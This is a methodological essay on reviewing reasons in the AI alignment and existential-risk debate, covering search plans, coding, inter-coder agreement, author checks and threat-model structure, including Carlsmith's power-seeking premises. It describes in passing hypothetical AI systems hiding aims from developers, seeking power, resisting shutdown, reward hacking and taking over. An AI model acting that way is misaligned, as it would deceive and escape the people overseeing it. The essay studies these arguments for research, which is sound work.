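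The survey was meant to map research projects, and its methods would need to change for a review of reasons. It leaves out policy, strategy and AI rights. Starting from a list of 120 safety researchers is an efficient way to find their work, but it will turn up few of their opponents. The team also looked for critiques by following citations and links between forum posts, but it describes its coverage of them as probably "severely lacking".

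### Reasons that nobody has published

No search can find every reason. An employee of an AI company may have become more or less worried about alignment after working with a model that nobody outside the company has used. If the employee publishes the conclusion without the evidence, reviewers can list the reason and record that outsiders cannot check it. But reviewers cannot list the reason if the company blocks its publication.

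A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched researchers' papers for unflattering implications, and that people avoided projects they did not expect to get cleared. A former researcher there said that claims about AI's benefits were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. If that is typical, the published record underrepresents company researchers' pessimistic reasons. However, these are anonymous accounts of one company. Transformer also reports that company leaders speak openly of catastrophic danger, partly to present their own firm as the responsible one. Reviewers should therefore expect some reasons to be missing from the published record, but can't be sure how much this favours either side.

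Governments may withhold reasons as well. McLean and colleagues found no military research on AGI risk, although an earlier survey had linked nine of 45 AGI projects to the military. They thought military work on AGI might be secret or might not address risk.

Medical researchers register trials before starting them, so others can notice when results fail to appear. AI companies have no such public register of their internal experiments. Reviewers can ask people at the companies which reasons are missing from the published literature, and report how many they asked and how many declined to answer. Personal contacts supplied about a quarter of the 495 sources in the audit, so asking may turn up useful sources even if nobody reveals a secret.

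### When to stop looking

If reviewers cannot find everything, they need another way to decide when to stop. The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall argues that completeness is not always the right goal, because a reviewer may capture all the relevant ideas without finding all the literature. *Reviewing Literature in Bioethics Research* (2015) sets out McDougall's alternative, the critical interpretive review, in which the reviewer answers a question, captures the key ideas that bear on it, analyses the literature as a whole and reports how they searched. With this approach, it makes sense to stop when further reading brings no new ideas, which qualitative researchers call theoretical saturation.

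Sofaer and Strech had already replied to this kind of argument in 2011. They say that philosophers already sample the literature until it seems to repeat itself, but don't use standard techniques for finding relevant texts or describe a search that others could repeat. Such sampling had worked poorly in informal reviews of post-trial access, as even the fullest left out most of the narrow types of reason. Sofaer and Strech add that reviewers with complete data can detect bias in the literature itself, by checking whether some arguments appear more often than others, in more influential journals or in a wider range of journals. They thought their own review showed signs of all three. A reviewer who stops at saturation would struggle to detect such patterns.

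A reviewer who stops at saturation may still miss rare reasons. Suppose a reason appears in a share *p* of the relevant texts, and the reviewer reads them in random order. The chance that *k* texts in a row lack the reason is (1 − *p*)^*k*. If one text in ten contains it, the chance that 20 in a row lack it is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If only one in 50 contains it, the chance is 0.98^20, or about 67%. So 20 texts with nothing new are fair evidence that the reviewer has found the common reasons, but very weak evidence that they have found the rare ones.

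Reviewers don't read in random order, which makes matters worse. A reviewer who follows links from one Alignment Forum post to another will soon stop finding new ideas, because the writers have read each other, and may then end the search without having read any critics. Sofaer and Strech could aim to find every publication on post-trial access, but that ideal is also out of reach for AI safety, because nobody can list every podcast, thread and company report that touches on alignment. A workable compromise is to search a fixed list of sources completely, use saturation only for the rest, and apply it to each camp separately.

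### A search plan for alignment difficulty

A team could apply that compromise to the reasons for and against the view that extending present methods will be enough to align AI systems more capable than people. The review might cover January 2024 to November 2026 and admit older works when an included text relies on them. Any text or transcript, peer-reviewed or not, would qualify if it gave at least one reason on either side. An experimental paper would qualify only if its authors said what their result implied for the question, which would exclude most of the hundreds of interpretability papers.

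The team would search these sources in full:

- Scopus, Web of Science and PhilPapers for journal articles, and a library catalogue for books
- the proceedings of the three main machine learning conferences and the main AI ethics conferences
- preprints on arXiv
- all Alignment Forum posts and all LessWrong posts on AI, with their comments
- research posts and model documentation from a list of companies and government institutes
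- transcripts from a list of podcasts and lecture series, and articles from a list of magazines and newsletters, including some that publish critics

Reviewers would write down each list before starting and take search terms from every camp. The groups below are rough, since many people use the vocabulary of more than one.

| Camp | Terms to start from |
|---|---|
| Forum writers and safety organisations | misalignment; scheming (a model hiding aims its developers would reject); corrigibility (letting people correct or shut down the system); scalable oversight (supervising work that people cannot fully check) |
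| Machine learning academics | steerability; human feedback; reward hacking (scoring well without doing the intended task) |
| AI ethics researchers | value alignment; accountability; auditing; sociotechnical |
| Critics of catastrophe arguments | doom; hype; unfalsifiable; existential risk |

The team would search databases for these terms combined with a term for AI. It should not require a word such as "difficult" or "unsolved", because an author can give a reason for optimism without using one. It would first read a few texts from each camp and add any synonyms it found, as the reviewers of first-in-human trials did.

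Two people would screen each record independently, save a dated copy of everything they include, and group different versions of the same argument. The shallow review gathered 3,300 candidates for one year, so three years and a longer list of sources could easily produce 10,000. If each screener spent a minute on each record, screening would take about 330 hours in total before anyone read a full text.

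The team would then follow citations and forum links outwards from the same number of starting texts in each camp. It would stop searching a camp after 30 relevant texts in a row had added no new narrow type of reason. By the formula above, a run of 30 texts would have about a 4% chance of missing a reason found in a tenth of that camp's texts, and about a 21% chance of missing one found in a twentieth. The review should state those figures so that readers know rare reasons may be missing.

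Before the search, someone outside the team would ask people from each camp to name important works on the question until the list reached 60. Leike's post, Christiano's interview and the book by Yudkowsky and Soares would probably be among them. The team would use 30, picked at random, to improve its search terms, and would not see the other 30 until the search was over. If it had found 27 of those, its recall (the share of relevant works it found) would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 74% to 97%. Even that estimate is probably too high, since famous works are the easiest to find. The team should also check which three it missed. If critics wrote all three, it should add more of the terms critics use, search again, and test the new search on works that were not on the first list.

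## Sorting reasons into types, with alignment difficulty as the example

After a search, reviewers turn the texts into a list of reasons by coding them, which means labelling passages by a fixed scheme. Strech and Sofaer's method, as Birchley and Ives describe it, has eight categories, which cover things such as what the argument is, the author's attitude to it and what it supposedly implies. Four codes matter most for the final list: the narrow type, the broad type, the direction (which side the reason supports) and the author's attitude (accepting the reason, rejecting it or only reporting it).

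Reviewers first mark each mention of a reason, and they can easily mistake a strong claim for one. For example, Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that superhuman machines would end life on Earth is a conclusion, as is Christiano's pessimism about current approaches to controlling superintelligence. Reviewers record such conclusions separately, as the publication's overall position, and look for the passages that support them. If one passage gives two reasons, they enter it twice.

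A narrow type should be specific enough that authors whose reasons fall under it are making the same point. If no existing type fits a mention, reviewers add one and may have to recode earlier passages. They code direction and attitude separately because authors often accept a reason that counts against their own view.

### Eight passages on alignment difficulty

The example question, taken from the search plan, is whether extensions of present methods will be enough to align AI systems more capable than people. Two of the eight passages come from *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* by Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), who think the risk deserves serious attention. Two come from Leike's hopeful post, one from *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* and one from Christiano. The other two are older and more optimistic. One is from a 2019 interview with Rohin Shah,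 an alignment researcher, and the other is from a 2018 magazine article by the psychologist Steven Pinker. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote both in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2023) to rebut them.

| Passage, in paraphrase | Narrow type | Broad type | Will present methods be enough? | Author's attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swoboda and colleagues: it is hard to state precisely what people want an AI system to do | Developers cannot fully specify goals | Specifying goals | No | Accepts, or only reports |
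| Pinker: choosing well between conflicting goals is part of intelligence | Intelligent systems will grasp what people want | Specifying goals | Yes | Accepts |
| Swoboda and colleagues: developers understand little of how their systems work, and tools for explaining them can mislead | Developers cannot tell what a model is doing | Understanding models | No | Accepts |
| Shah: more powerful systems will be easier to understand | Understanding improves with capability | Understanding models | Yes | Accepts |
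| Leike: simple additions to training data nearly eliminated one kind of misconduct | Known fixes work | Evidence from present models | Yes | Accepts |
| *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*: most current language models are pretty well aligned | Present models behave well | Evidence from present models | Yes | Accepts |
| Leike: nobody knows how to align systems whose work people can no longer follow | People cannot check superhuman work | Systems beyond human checking | No | Accepts |
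| Christiano: the plan is to hope that AI systems will find the solution | AI systems may solve the problem | Systems beyond human checking | Yes or no | Accepts |

Two of these rows are concessions. Leike is hopeful overall but accepts a reason on the other side, and *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* does the reverse. A coder who inferred each reason's direction from the publication's overall position would get both rows wrong.

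Shah's sentence shows why the attitude code applies to a publication rather than a reason. A reviewer who included both the interview and the survey that quotes it would record the same narrow type twice, once as accepted by Shah and once as rejected by Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy. Without the attitude code, the rebuttal would look like a second endorsement of Shah's reason.

Shah appears to contradict Swoboda and colleagues about how well models can be understood, but both could be right. Swoboda and colleagues are describing present systems. According to Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, Shah accepts that these are hard to understand but expects better systems to be clearer because they will have to learn the concepts people use. Grouping reasons by broad type can therefore help readers find possible disagreements, but it doesn't show whether the reasons conflict.

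The first passage in the table has two defensible codes for attitude. Swoboda and colleagues introduce it as part of a rough outline of the case that others make for existential risk, so one coder might record that they only report it. Another coder might notice that they go on to mention "our inability to correctly specify what we actually desire" as though it were a plain fact, and that they later defend the case against its critics. This coder would record that they accept it. (The passage is also one step in a five-step argument, and a coder who files each step separately loses the links between them.)

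Christiano's passage could reasonably be coded in either direction. Under the plan, present methods might be enough, since people could use them to build AI systems that then find the solution. Leike offers much the same plan as a reason for hope. But saying that people must hope for a solution also means admitting that they don't have one. A coder could choose a direction by noting that Christiano is fairly pessimistic overall, but would then be using the author's conclusion to decide what counts as a reason for it. It would be better for the team to agree on a written rule, such as marking the direction as unclear whenever the passage itself doesn't settle it, and to report how many passages fell under the rule.

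### Measuring how far coders agree

If two people code the same passages separately, the simplest measure of their agreement is the percentage of passages to which they gave the same code. This figure can flatter them, because two people who coded at random would also agree some of the time. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction in 1960, and Cohen's kappa is now the standard measure for two coders. If *a* is the share of passages on which they agree and *c* is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

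*κ* = (*a* − *c*) ÷ (1 − *c*).

Kappa is 1 when the coders always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. Suppose two people code the direction of 100 reasons about alignment, using "yes" for reasons to think present methods will be enough and "no" for reasons to think they won't.

| | Second coder: no | Second coder: yes |
|---|---|---|
| First coder: no | 60 | 10 |
| First coder: yes | 10 | 20 |

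They agree on 80 of the 100 passages. Each labeled 70 passages "no" and 30 "yes", so they would agree by chance on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 of the passages. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, which is moderate by a common rule of thumb.

The correction for chance matters most when most of the literature takes one side. Suppose each coder had marked 90 passages "no" and ten "yes", but they had no "yes" passages in common. They would still agree on 80 passages, all of them pessimistic. Agreement by chance would be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, which makes kappa about −0.11, slightly worse than chance. A team that reported only "80% agreement" would hide that its coders never agreed on an optimistic reason. This could easily happen with posts from a forum where most writers think alignment is hard.

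Kappa also leaves out cases where one coder saw a reason and the other saw a conclusion or an aside, because coders can calculate it only for passages that both marked as reasons. Basic kappa also treats all disagreements alike, so two coders who choose neighbouring types, such as "developers cannot specify goals" and "developers specify the wrong goals", lower the score as much as two who choose unrelated types. Such near misses are likely to be frequent with a scheme as fine as Sofaer and Strech's 235 narrow types. It would help if reviewers reported kappa separately for type, direction and attitude, because a good overall figure could hide poor agreement on one of them.

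### Asking the authors

Two coders can agree and both be wrong, particularly if they trained together. In *Did we describe what you meant?*, Mertz and colleagues checked Sofaer and Strech's review of access to trial drugs another way, by asking the people who wrote the passages. In 2011 and 2012 they emailed questionnaires about 64 of the 75 publications. Each questionnaire listed every passage the reviewers had taken from the publication, with the codes they had given it. The author could mark a code as correct or incorrect and explain any mistake. A final chart showed what the reviewers took the publication's overall position to be.

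They received 19 replies, of which 13 were complete, a response rate of 20%. These 13 covered 98 passages. The authors accepted all the codes for 77 of them (79%) and disputed at least one code for the other 21. Marcel Mertz, who had not taken part in the original coding, then rechecked the 21 and agreed with the author on 14. By that count, the reviewers had coded 84 of the 98 passages correctly (86%).

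The recheck could only raise the reviewers' score, because Mertz looked again at the passages that authors had disputed but not at the 77 they had accepted. Authors may have accepted some of those without much thought. Mertz and colleagues list carelessness and failure to reread the paper among the possible sources of authors' errors. Mertz was also working with the two people whose coding was being tested. The 86% figure is therefore best read as the more favourable of two estimates.

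According to the study's text, 11 of the 14 confirmed errors were about the author's stance. The reviewers had recorded that an author endorsed a reason or took a position when the author had not, or the other way round. The study's table lists nine of those 11 under the code for whether a reason supports or opposes access, so it is not entirely clear which code was wrong. The other three errors were about the type of reason. For example, the reviewers had filed one passage under "legality" although it mentioned no legislation, and another under "charity" although the author had explicitly denied that charity was a reason for access. Some of the authors' other complaints were requests for finer wording, such as "psychological harm" in place of "psychological health".

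Mistaking an author's stance is worse than choosing a slightly wrong label, because it can put the author on the wrong side of the debate. Such mistakes are easy to make in the alignment literature, because authors concede points to the other camp, and sceptics and their critics quote each other at length.

A 20% response rate allows only modest conclusions. If the 98 passages were a random sample of the 781 in the review, a 95% confidence interval for the share coded correctly would run from about 77% to 91%. But the passages came from only 13 publications, and 34 came from a single one. A coder who misunderstands one author may misread many passages in the same way, so the real uncertainty is larger. The authors who replied may also differ from those who did not. Of the six who explained why they declined, one was critical of reviews of reasons in general and two did not know the method.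 Mertz and colleagues call the check "at most a partial success". It gives fair evidence that the reviewers mostly understood the 13 publications, and some reason to expect that errors elsewhere were also about stance, but no direct evidence about the other 62 publications.

Shorter questionnaires might not have helped much. Half of those for the 64 publications contained six passages or fewer, and the most common number was two, yet 70% of the authors did not reply. The age of the publications may have been a bigger obstacle, since some dated from the early 1990s. Reviewers of alignment arguments would be asking about recent texts, and many of the authors answer comments on their posts. But people's views change as new models appear, and an author who has become more worried since 2024 may "correct" an accurate code to match what they think now. Reviewers should ask what the passage meant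 when the author wrote it, though even then the author's answer isn't final. Mertz and colleagues hold that neither the author nor the reviewer has a clear privilege in deciding what a published text means.

### Whether sorting can be neutral

An author check can show whether a passage fits the type that reviewers gave it, but it is a weak test of whether they chose the right types. Birchley and Ives think no choice of types could be neutral. Strech and Sofaer wanted their method to leave evaluation to the reader, but Birchley and Ives say it just moves the evaluation down one level, because reviewers have to judge whether two reasons are similar enough to share a type and then choose words to describe that type.

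They support this with research on how people use concepts. People class apples as fruit more quickly and consistently than they class olives. With a vague concept such as "heap", the same person may give different answers about the same pile at different times. The most worrying result is that when participants classified actions that led to the death of a foetus as "killing" or "letting die", their answers followed the moral beliefs they already held. If reviewers sort reasons in the same way, their opinions will influence readers through a list that looks neutral.

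The eight passages on alignment show how this could happen without any bad faith. The table groups them by subject, so a reader would conclude that people disagree about several separate technical matters. Another reviewer could group the same passages by how capable the AI systems are. One group, about present models, would include Leike's result about training data, the remark that current models are pretty well aligned and the complaint that developers don't understand their systems. Most of the other passages would go in a second group, about systems that nobody has built. The disagreement would then appear to be mainly about how far today's results will carry over to those systems. Both schemes are accurate, but each amounts to a view of what the debate is about.

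One reply from defenders of the method is that clinical reviewers use judgement too. Birchley and Ives grant this, and mention two clinical reviews from about the same time whose authors selected different articles and drew different conclusions, but they think there is more room for judgement when the material is argument. They are probably right, but that is more a reason to measure the disagreement between reviewers, as kappa allows, and publish it than to stop sorting.

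A defender can also point out that much sorting is easy. Birchley and Ives themselves suggest that an experienced bioethicist may have little trouble telling whether a reason supports autonomy or coercion. The author check lends this some support, since the authors disputed the type of reason in ten passages and Mertz upheld only three of the complaints. But the authors were judging types that someone else had drawn up, so the result is better evidence of how well the reviewers applied their scheme than of whether the scheme was fair.

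Reviewers could also avoid the most loaded words. Participants in the experiment had to choose between two terms that already contain a moral judgement, but reviewers could describe what the person did and leave the verb "kill" to the authors. In the alignment literature, they could write that a model gave a false account of its actions, without deciding whether to call this "deception" or "error". This does not work when the loaded word is itself the reason. An author who objects that a drug trial exploits its participants is making a different point from one who objects that it pays them little.

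The most practical reply is to publish every passage with its codes, so that anyone who dislikes the scheme can sort the passages again. This would satisfy other researchers, but it would do less for the official the list was meant to serve, who has time to read only the finished list. Still, Birchley and Ives's objection is strongest against a classification that claims to be neutral and definitive. They accept that people can agree about ethical concepts given enough explanation and argument, and a reviewer who explains and defends a scheme is providing both.

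### Reviews from opposed standpoints

Reviews of the debate about catastrophic AI risk show how much a reviewer's standpoint can shape the categories when the reviewer isn't trying to be neutral. All of them were written to evaluate the arguments, and none followed Strech and Sofaer's method, so they are only weak evidence of what happens when reviewers try to be neutral.

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy collected arguments from people who doubt that AI is very dangerous, and sorted them "by the type of mistaken thinking involved". Their headings include "Crux of Time Illusion", "Giving Up on Even Trying & Large Assumptions of Faith" and "Gatekeeping, Ad Hominem, Authority Bias". Headings like these label a sceptical reason as mistaken before the reader has seen it, and leave no category for a sound one. Shah's claim that more powerful systems will be easier to understand appears under the heading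 about giving up and faith, although Shah works on making AI safe and gave an argument for the claim. Pinker's point about conflicting goals appears under a heading about the illusion that things are impossible. Someone looking for reasons about alignment difficulty would have to search the whole survey.

The categories also overlap. The argument that people could just turn a dangerous AI system off appears under both a heading about people staying in control and the one about giving up and faith. Two coders using this scheme independently would probably have low agreement, as measured by kappa, even if they shared the authors' opinions.

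An earlier paper by one of the same authors suggests that opinions alone do not determine the scheme. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), Yampolskiy held much the same view of the sceptics and accused many of them of bias and conflicts of interest. But he sorted their objections into six groups: priorities, technical matters, AI safety, ethics, bias and miscellaneous. Apart from "biased objections", these labels name subjects, and a sceptic could accept most of them. Many objections changed groups when Yampolskiy and Ambartsoumean drew up the later scheme. The idea that a superintelligent system would be benevolent moved from ethics to the heading about giving up and faith, and the idea that regulation will prevent problems moved from miscellaneous to a heading about wrongly using history to predict the future. So someone with strong opinions can write fairly neutral labels, and the same person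 may group the reasons differently another time.

In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for tacit assumptions and rhetorical devices in 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, which they found by searching Scopus and Web of Science in September 2024. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper with a coding sheet, but they don't report how often they agreed. Their categories cover how authors compare AI with people, which "speculative assumptions" they make about loss of control, how they predict its timing, whether they consider material and political conditions, and who speaks for whom.

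These categories capture few of the reasons that authors give. For example, the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued that agents built on language models could ease three problems of alignment: systems may be rewarded for the wrong thing, learn goals that misfire in new situations, or be impossible to interpret. A reviewer of reasons would record three reasons for optimism from that passage. Bareis and colleagues mention the three problems in passing, but use the paper as an example of authors calculating probabilities for speculative events, which they think creates an "aura of perceived objectivity". They treat critics differently. When the philosopher David Thorstad objects that growth in AI will run into physical limits and falling research productivity, they set out his objection as an argument.

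Swoboda and colleagues defend concern about existential risk, and one of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development. They still gave the three popular arguments they reconstruct against that concern names that the other side could accept. The Distraction Argument is that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harms. The Argument from Human Frailty is that AI is dangerous only in combination with human failings, so working on those failings is enough. The Checkpoints for Intervention Argument is that people will have several chances to stop a dangerous system before it can cause the worst harm. They write out each argument as numbered premises and conclude that none gives a compelling reason to discount the risk.

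Their standpoint may have influenced the content of the categories more than the labels. They say they are not much concerned with whether the reconstructions match what any particular critic meant, so there is also nobody to send an author check to. They test a version of the frailty argument whose conclusion is that there is "little need to devote significant resources" to scenarios in which AI takes over. They accept that dealing with human limitations can reduce many serious risks, so their objection would not apply to a critic who claimed only that.

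They also picked the three arguments they believed were most popular, without counting, and as a result left out a reason that bears directly on alignment. In their introduction they quote the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who says that a focus on existential threats takes attention from more important things, and also doubts that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. Her first point became the Distraction Argument, but none of the three arguments includes her second.

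The differences are easiest to see when one follows two common sceptical reasons through all four works.

| Review | Talk of existential risk distracts from present harms | People could switch a dangerous system off |
|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy | An objection about priorities | A technical objection |
| Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy | A mistake: "Something Else Takes Priority" | A mistake, under two headings |
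| Swoboda and colleagues | An argument they find largely unsupported | The last of five checkpoints, which they find unconvincing |
| Bareis and colleagues | A point they make themselves | No category |

Bareis and colleagues justify their review partly by arguing that resources spent on one imagined future are unavailable for other problems. Another team of reviewers classifies this argument as a fallacy. A reader who consulted only one of these works would get a list of reasons, but would also absorb the reviewers' verdict on them from how they arranged the list.

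Mertz and colleagues suggest that a second, independent team could repeat a review's analysis to check its coding. If the subject is contested, the two teams should also hold opposing views on it. One coder who shares Leike's hopes and another who shares Christiano's doubts could sort the same 100 passages on alignment, first with a common scheme and then each with their own. Their kappa in the first round would show how much their opinions affected the way they applied the categories. In the second round, any broad type that both came up with independently would probably reflect the literature, and the review could print the two sets of remaining types side by side. The coders should also ask some of the authors whether the label on their reason is fair. Shah would probably accept "understanding improves with capability" but not "large assumptions of faith".

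## Keeping the structure of an argument, with threat models as the example

A list of reasons does not show how the reasons depend on one another, even if every author accepts the label on their reason. Suppose three witnesses each say they saw a suspect near a burgled house. If one of them is lying, the other two accounts still count as evidence. Now suppose the argument against the suspect is that the burglar must have had a key, only the suspect and one other person had keys, and the other person was abroad. If any of those claims is false, the argument fails. Philosophers call the witnesses' evidence convergent and the argument about the keys linked.

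A threat model is mostly a linked argument, because its later steps depend on the earlier ones. If reviewers file each step under its own narrow type, the steps will look like independent reasons for the same conclusion. Readers will not know which steps depend on each other, which step a critic is objecting to, or how much of the argument still holds if the critic is right.

### Six premises and one product

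Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) sets out a threat model as six premises about the years up to 2070 and gives each a probability.

| Premise | Probability, if the earlier premises are true | All premises so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People will be able to build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand what they could gain from power | 65% | 65% |
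| 2. There will be strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It will be much harder to build such systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that do great damage, say over $1 trillion in total | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
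| 6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning roughly that it drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the product to 5% and said he would probably add a percentage point or two for scenarios that do not quite fit the premises. In May 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10%. The note announcing this gives only the new total, so it does not show which premises he had come to find more likely.

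A reviewer who coded these premises separately would record six reasons to expect a catastrophe. The later premises assume that the third is true, so someone who rejects the third has no argument left, though the coding would show five remaining reasons. Carlsmith gives 65% to the fourth premise partly because, if the second and third hold, people are probably building dangerous systems that some of them are tempted to use. That 65% doesn't apply if the third premise is false. A reader who is certain of the first premise, on the other hand, can divide the total by that premise's probability, which raises it to 7.9%.

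Rejecting a premise does not show that people are safe, either. Carlsmith calls his figure a lower bound, even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI before 2070. For example, researchers might build such systems out of curiosity, without any strong incentive, or less sophisticated systems might seek power.

### When premises depend on each other

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one assumes that the earlier premises are true. Suppose a reader judges each premise separately and arrives at the same six figures. Suppose also that the third, fourth and fifth premises all depend on how careful companies and governments are, and that the reader thinks a careful world and a careless one are equally likely. The figures below for the two worlds are invented.

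| Premise | Careful world | Careless world | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| 4 | 40% | 90% | 65% |
| 5 | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| All three | 0.4% | 44.1% | 22.3% |

If the reader multiplies the three averages, they get 10.4%. The right answer is 22.3%, because in a careless world the three premises tend to be true together. With the other premises unchanged, correcting this raises the probability of catastrophe from 5% to 11%, although the reader has not changed their mind about any single premise. Carlsmith warns that people may find it hard to imagine what they would believe if the earlier premises had come true, and so treat the premises as less closely related than they are.

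The number of premises can also affect the answer. A person who is reluctant to give any premise more than 90% cannot get above 53% with six premises or 28% with twelve, however good the case. But using very few premises can hide how many things have to go wrong. Carlsmith tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He did not consider this much of a check, because he was already used to thinking in terms of six premises. When he put low and high estimates into the original version, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

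With a range that wide, single probabilities may not be the right tool. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends using two numbers where people are mainly ignorant. In its example, one side of a die certainly has a star and three others might, so the "belief" that a star will come up is 1/6 and its "plausibility" is 4/6. A reviewer could report both numbers for each premise, and a wide gap would show that the estimate is mostly guesswork. Readers would still need to know how the premises depend on each other.

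In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reverse the calculation and identify four ways humanity could survive. Scientific barriers could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people could ban the research. If extremely powerful systems do appear, their goals may keep them from destroying humanity, or people may be able to detect and disable the dangerous ones. Humanity needs only one of these to work, so the reasons for optimism are convergent even though the argument for catastrophe is linked.

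Cappelen and colleagues estimate each safeguard on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed. If each then has a 70% chance of working, the chance that all four fail is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. But whatever defeated the first two might also weaken the others. If the last two have only a 30% chance each, the risk is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 4.4%. They conclude that an optimist would need unreasonable confidence to rule out a significant risk. They like this framing partly because sceptics must then explain how humanity survives. A sceptic may reply that those predicting a catastrophe should make their case first. A reviewer who adopts either layout therefore takes a position on who has the burden of proof.

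### Separate arguments, and objections that fit only some of them

A plain list works better for arguments that do not depend on each other. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, published in 2024 by the small research group AI Impacts, gives each argument a short set of premises and some counterarguments. One argument is about capable AI systems with bad goals. Others are about people using AI to develop catastrophic weapons, competition that harms everyone involved, and the danger of relying on systems that nobody understands. Refuting the argument about weapons would not refute the other nine.

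The total risk from the ten arguments depends on how much they overlap. If each described an independent 2% chance of catastrophe, the total would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, but if all ten described the same 2% chance, it would be 2%. AI Impacts warns in a footnote that the arguments often do not involve independent scenarios or evidence, but does not mark which ones overlap. The number ten is also partly a choice. A working version from June 2024, AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, has 11 arguments. The published list appears to combine three of those 11, about destructive technologies, lone actors and accidents, into one, and it adds an argument from expert opinion.

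The counterarguments are also only loosely tied to the parts of the arguments they apply to. One of the ten arguments is that humans dominate other species because of their superior abilities, so a "species" of superior AI systems would dominate humans. AI Impacts lists three replies to it. Two are reasons to doubt that intelligence explains dominance. For instance, elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not clearly dominated them. The third is that powerful countries do not usually wipe out weaker ones. Even if so, the more capable side may still be in control, so this reply bears only on how bad that would be. Readers have to work out for themselves that it would not reassure someone who fears losing control more than extinction.

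Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, review fewer arguments but keep more of their structure. They divide the power-seeking argument into four questions: why AI systems might seek power, how they might get it, why this could be catastrophic, and why people would deploy such systems anyway. The answers rely on two claims about goals. The instrumental convergence thesis is that certain subgoals, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown, are useful for many final goals. The orthogonality thesis is that a system can combine any level of intelligence with almost any final goal. Bales and colleagues say which claim each objection concerns, so a reader can work out what would be left of the argument if the objection succeeded.

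| Objection | Claim it concerns | What it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system might avoid improving itself, because it could not control the goals of its improved successor | Self-improvement is a useful subgoal for most goals | Other subgoals, such as acquiring resources |
| A generally intelligent system would reflect on its goals and revise them | Orthogonality | Instrumental convergence |
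| Training and human intentions will shape the goals of real systems, so what holds for most possible goals may not matter | The relevance of both theses | Arguments about the particular goals that training produces |
| People can build advanced AI that has no goals in the relevant sense | AI systems will have goals | Human misuse of AI, and other harms that need no goals |

A recent objection shows why it is useful to record these links. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the power-seeking argument needs a strong version of the instrumental convergence thesis, and that the leading defences of the thesis, including mathematical theorems, do not establish it. A reviewer who mapped Carlsmith's argument, instead of only listing reasons for and against it, would link this objection to both the third and the fourth premise, since both assume that systems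 with flawed objectives will tend to seek power. A reader who halved both probabilities after reading Thorstad would cut the total from 5% to 1.3%, but would have no reason to worry less about AI-designed weapons. And as Bales and colleagues point out in a footnote, people could give AI systems power-seeking goals on purpose, in which case the argument would not need instrumental convergence.

Reviewers who match premises from different authors can alter them without meaning to. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) contains a table that pairs Carlsmith's premises with its own claims, and states that they are not identical. His deadline of 2070 becomes "the not-too-distant future". He requires AI systems to understand what they would gain from power over people, whereas the review claims that some will know they are AI systems and whether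 they are in training. A system could know that it was in training without understanding much about power, so evidence for the review's claim is not necessarily evidence for his.

### Harms that add up

Some threat models do not consist of necessary steps. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, a sudden event such as a takeover by superintelligent AI, with an "accumulative" one. In the accumulative account, AI causes many lesser harms over a long period, including misinformation, loss of privacy, unfair automated decisions, unaccountable companies, malicious use, and political and economic instability. These harms make each other worse and gradually weaken society's ability to recover. Eventually, a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

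A simple model with invented numbers shows how this differs from a chain. Suppose a society starts with 100 units of resilience, six kinds of harm remove ten units each, and a shock will then destroy any society that has fewer than 55. With all six harms the society is down to 40 and collapses. If people prevent any one of the harms, it has 50 and still collapses, but if they prevent any two, it has 60 and survives. So none of the harms is necessary for the catastrophe, and none is sufficient. In Carlsmith's argument, every additional premise makes the catastrophe less likely. Here, every additional harm makes it more likely. (The model leaves out the interactions between harms, which Kasirzadeh considers important.)

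A reviewer who coded the passages one at a time would probably miss this argument. They would file a paragraph on misinformation under misinformation, where it would look like a reason to expect serious but limited harm, and they might not record the claim that the harms combine. A team could also exclude the argument by how it defines catastrophe. Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event". A team that adopted Ord's definition would screen out the accumulative account before coding anything.

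Kasirzadeh suggests how researchers might set the threshold at which lesser harms become existential, but leaves its value to other work. Without that value, it is hard to say what observation would count against the hypothesis. A reviewer could note the missing value next to the reason, as they would note a missing premise in a chain.

### Working out which arguments stand

Computer scientists have a formal method for working out which arguments can be accepted after an exchange of arguments and rebuttals. Phan Minh Dung proposed it in 1995. It represents the exchange as an abstract argumentation framework, which is a pair (*A*, *R*), where *A* is a set of arguments and *R* is a list of which arguments attack which. The framework is called abstract because it includes nothing else about the arguments.

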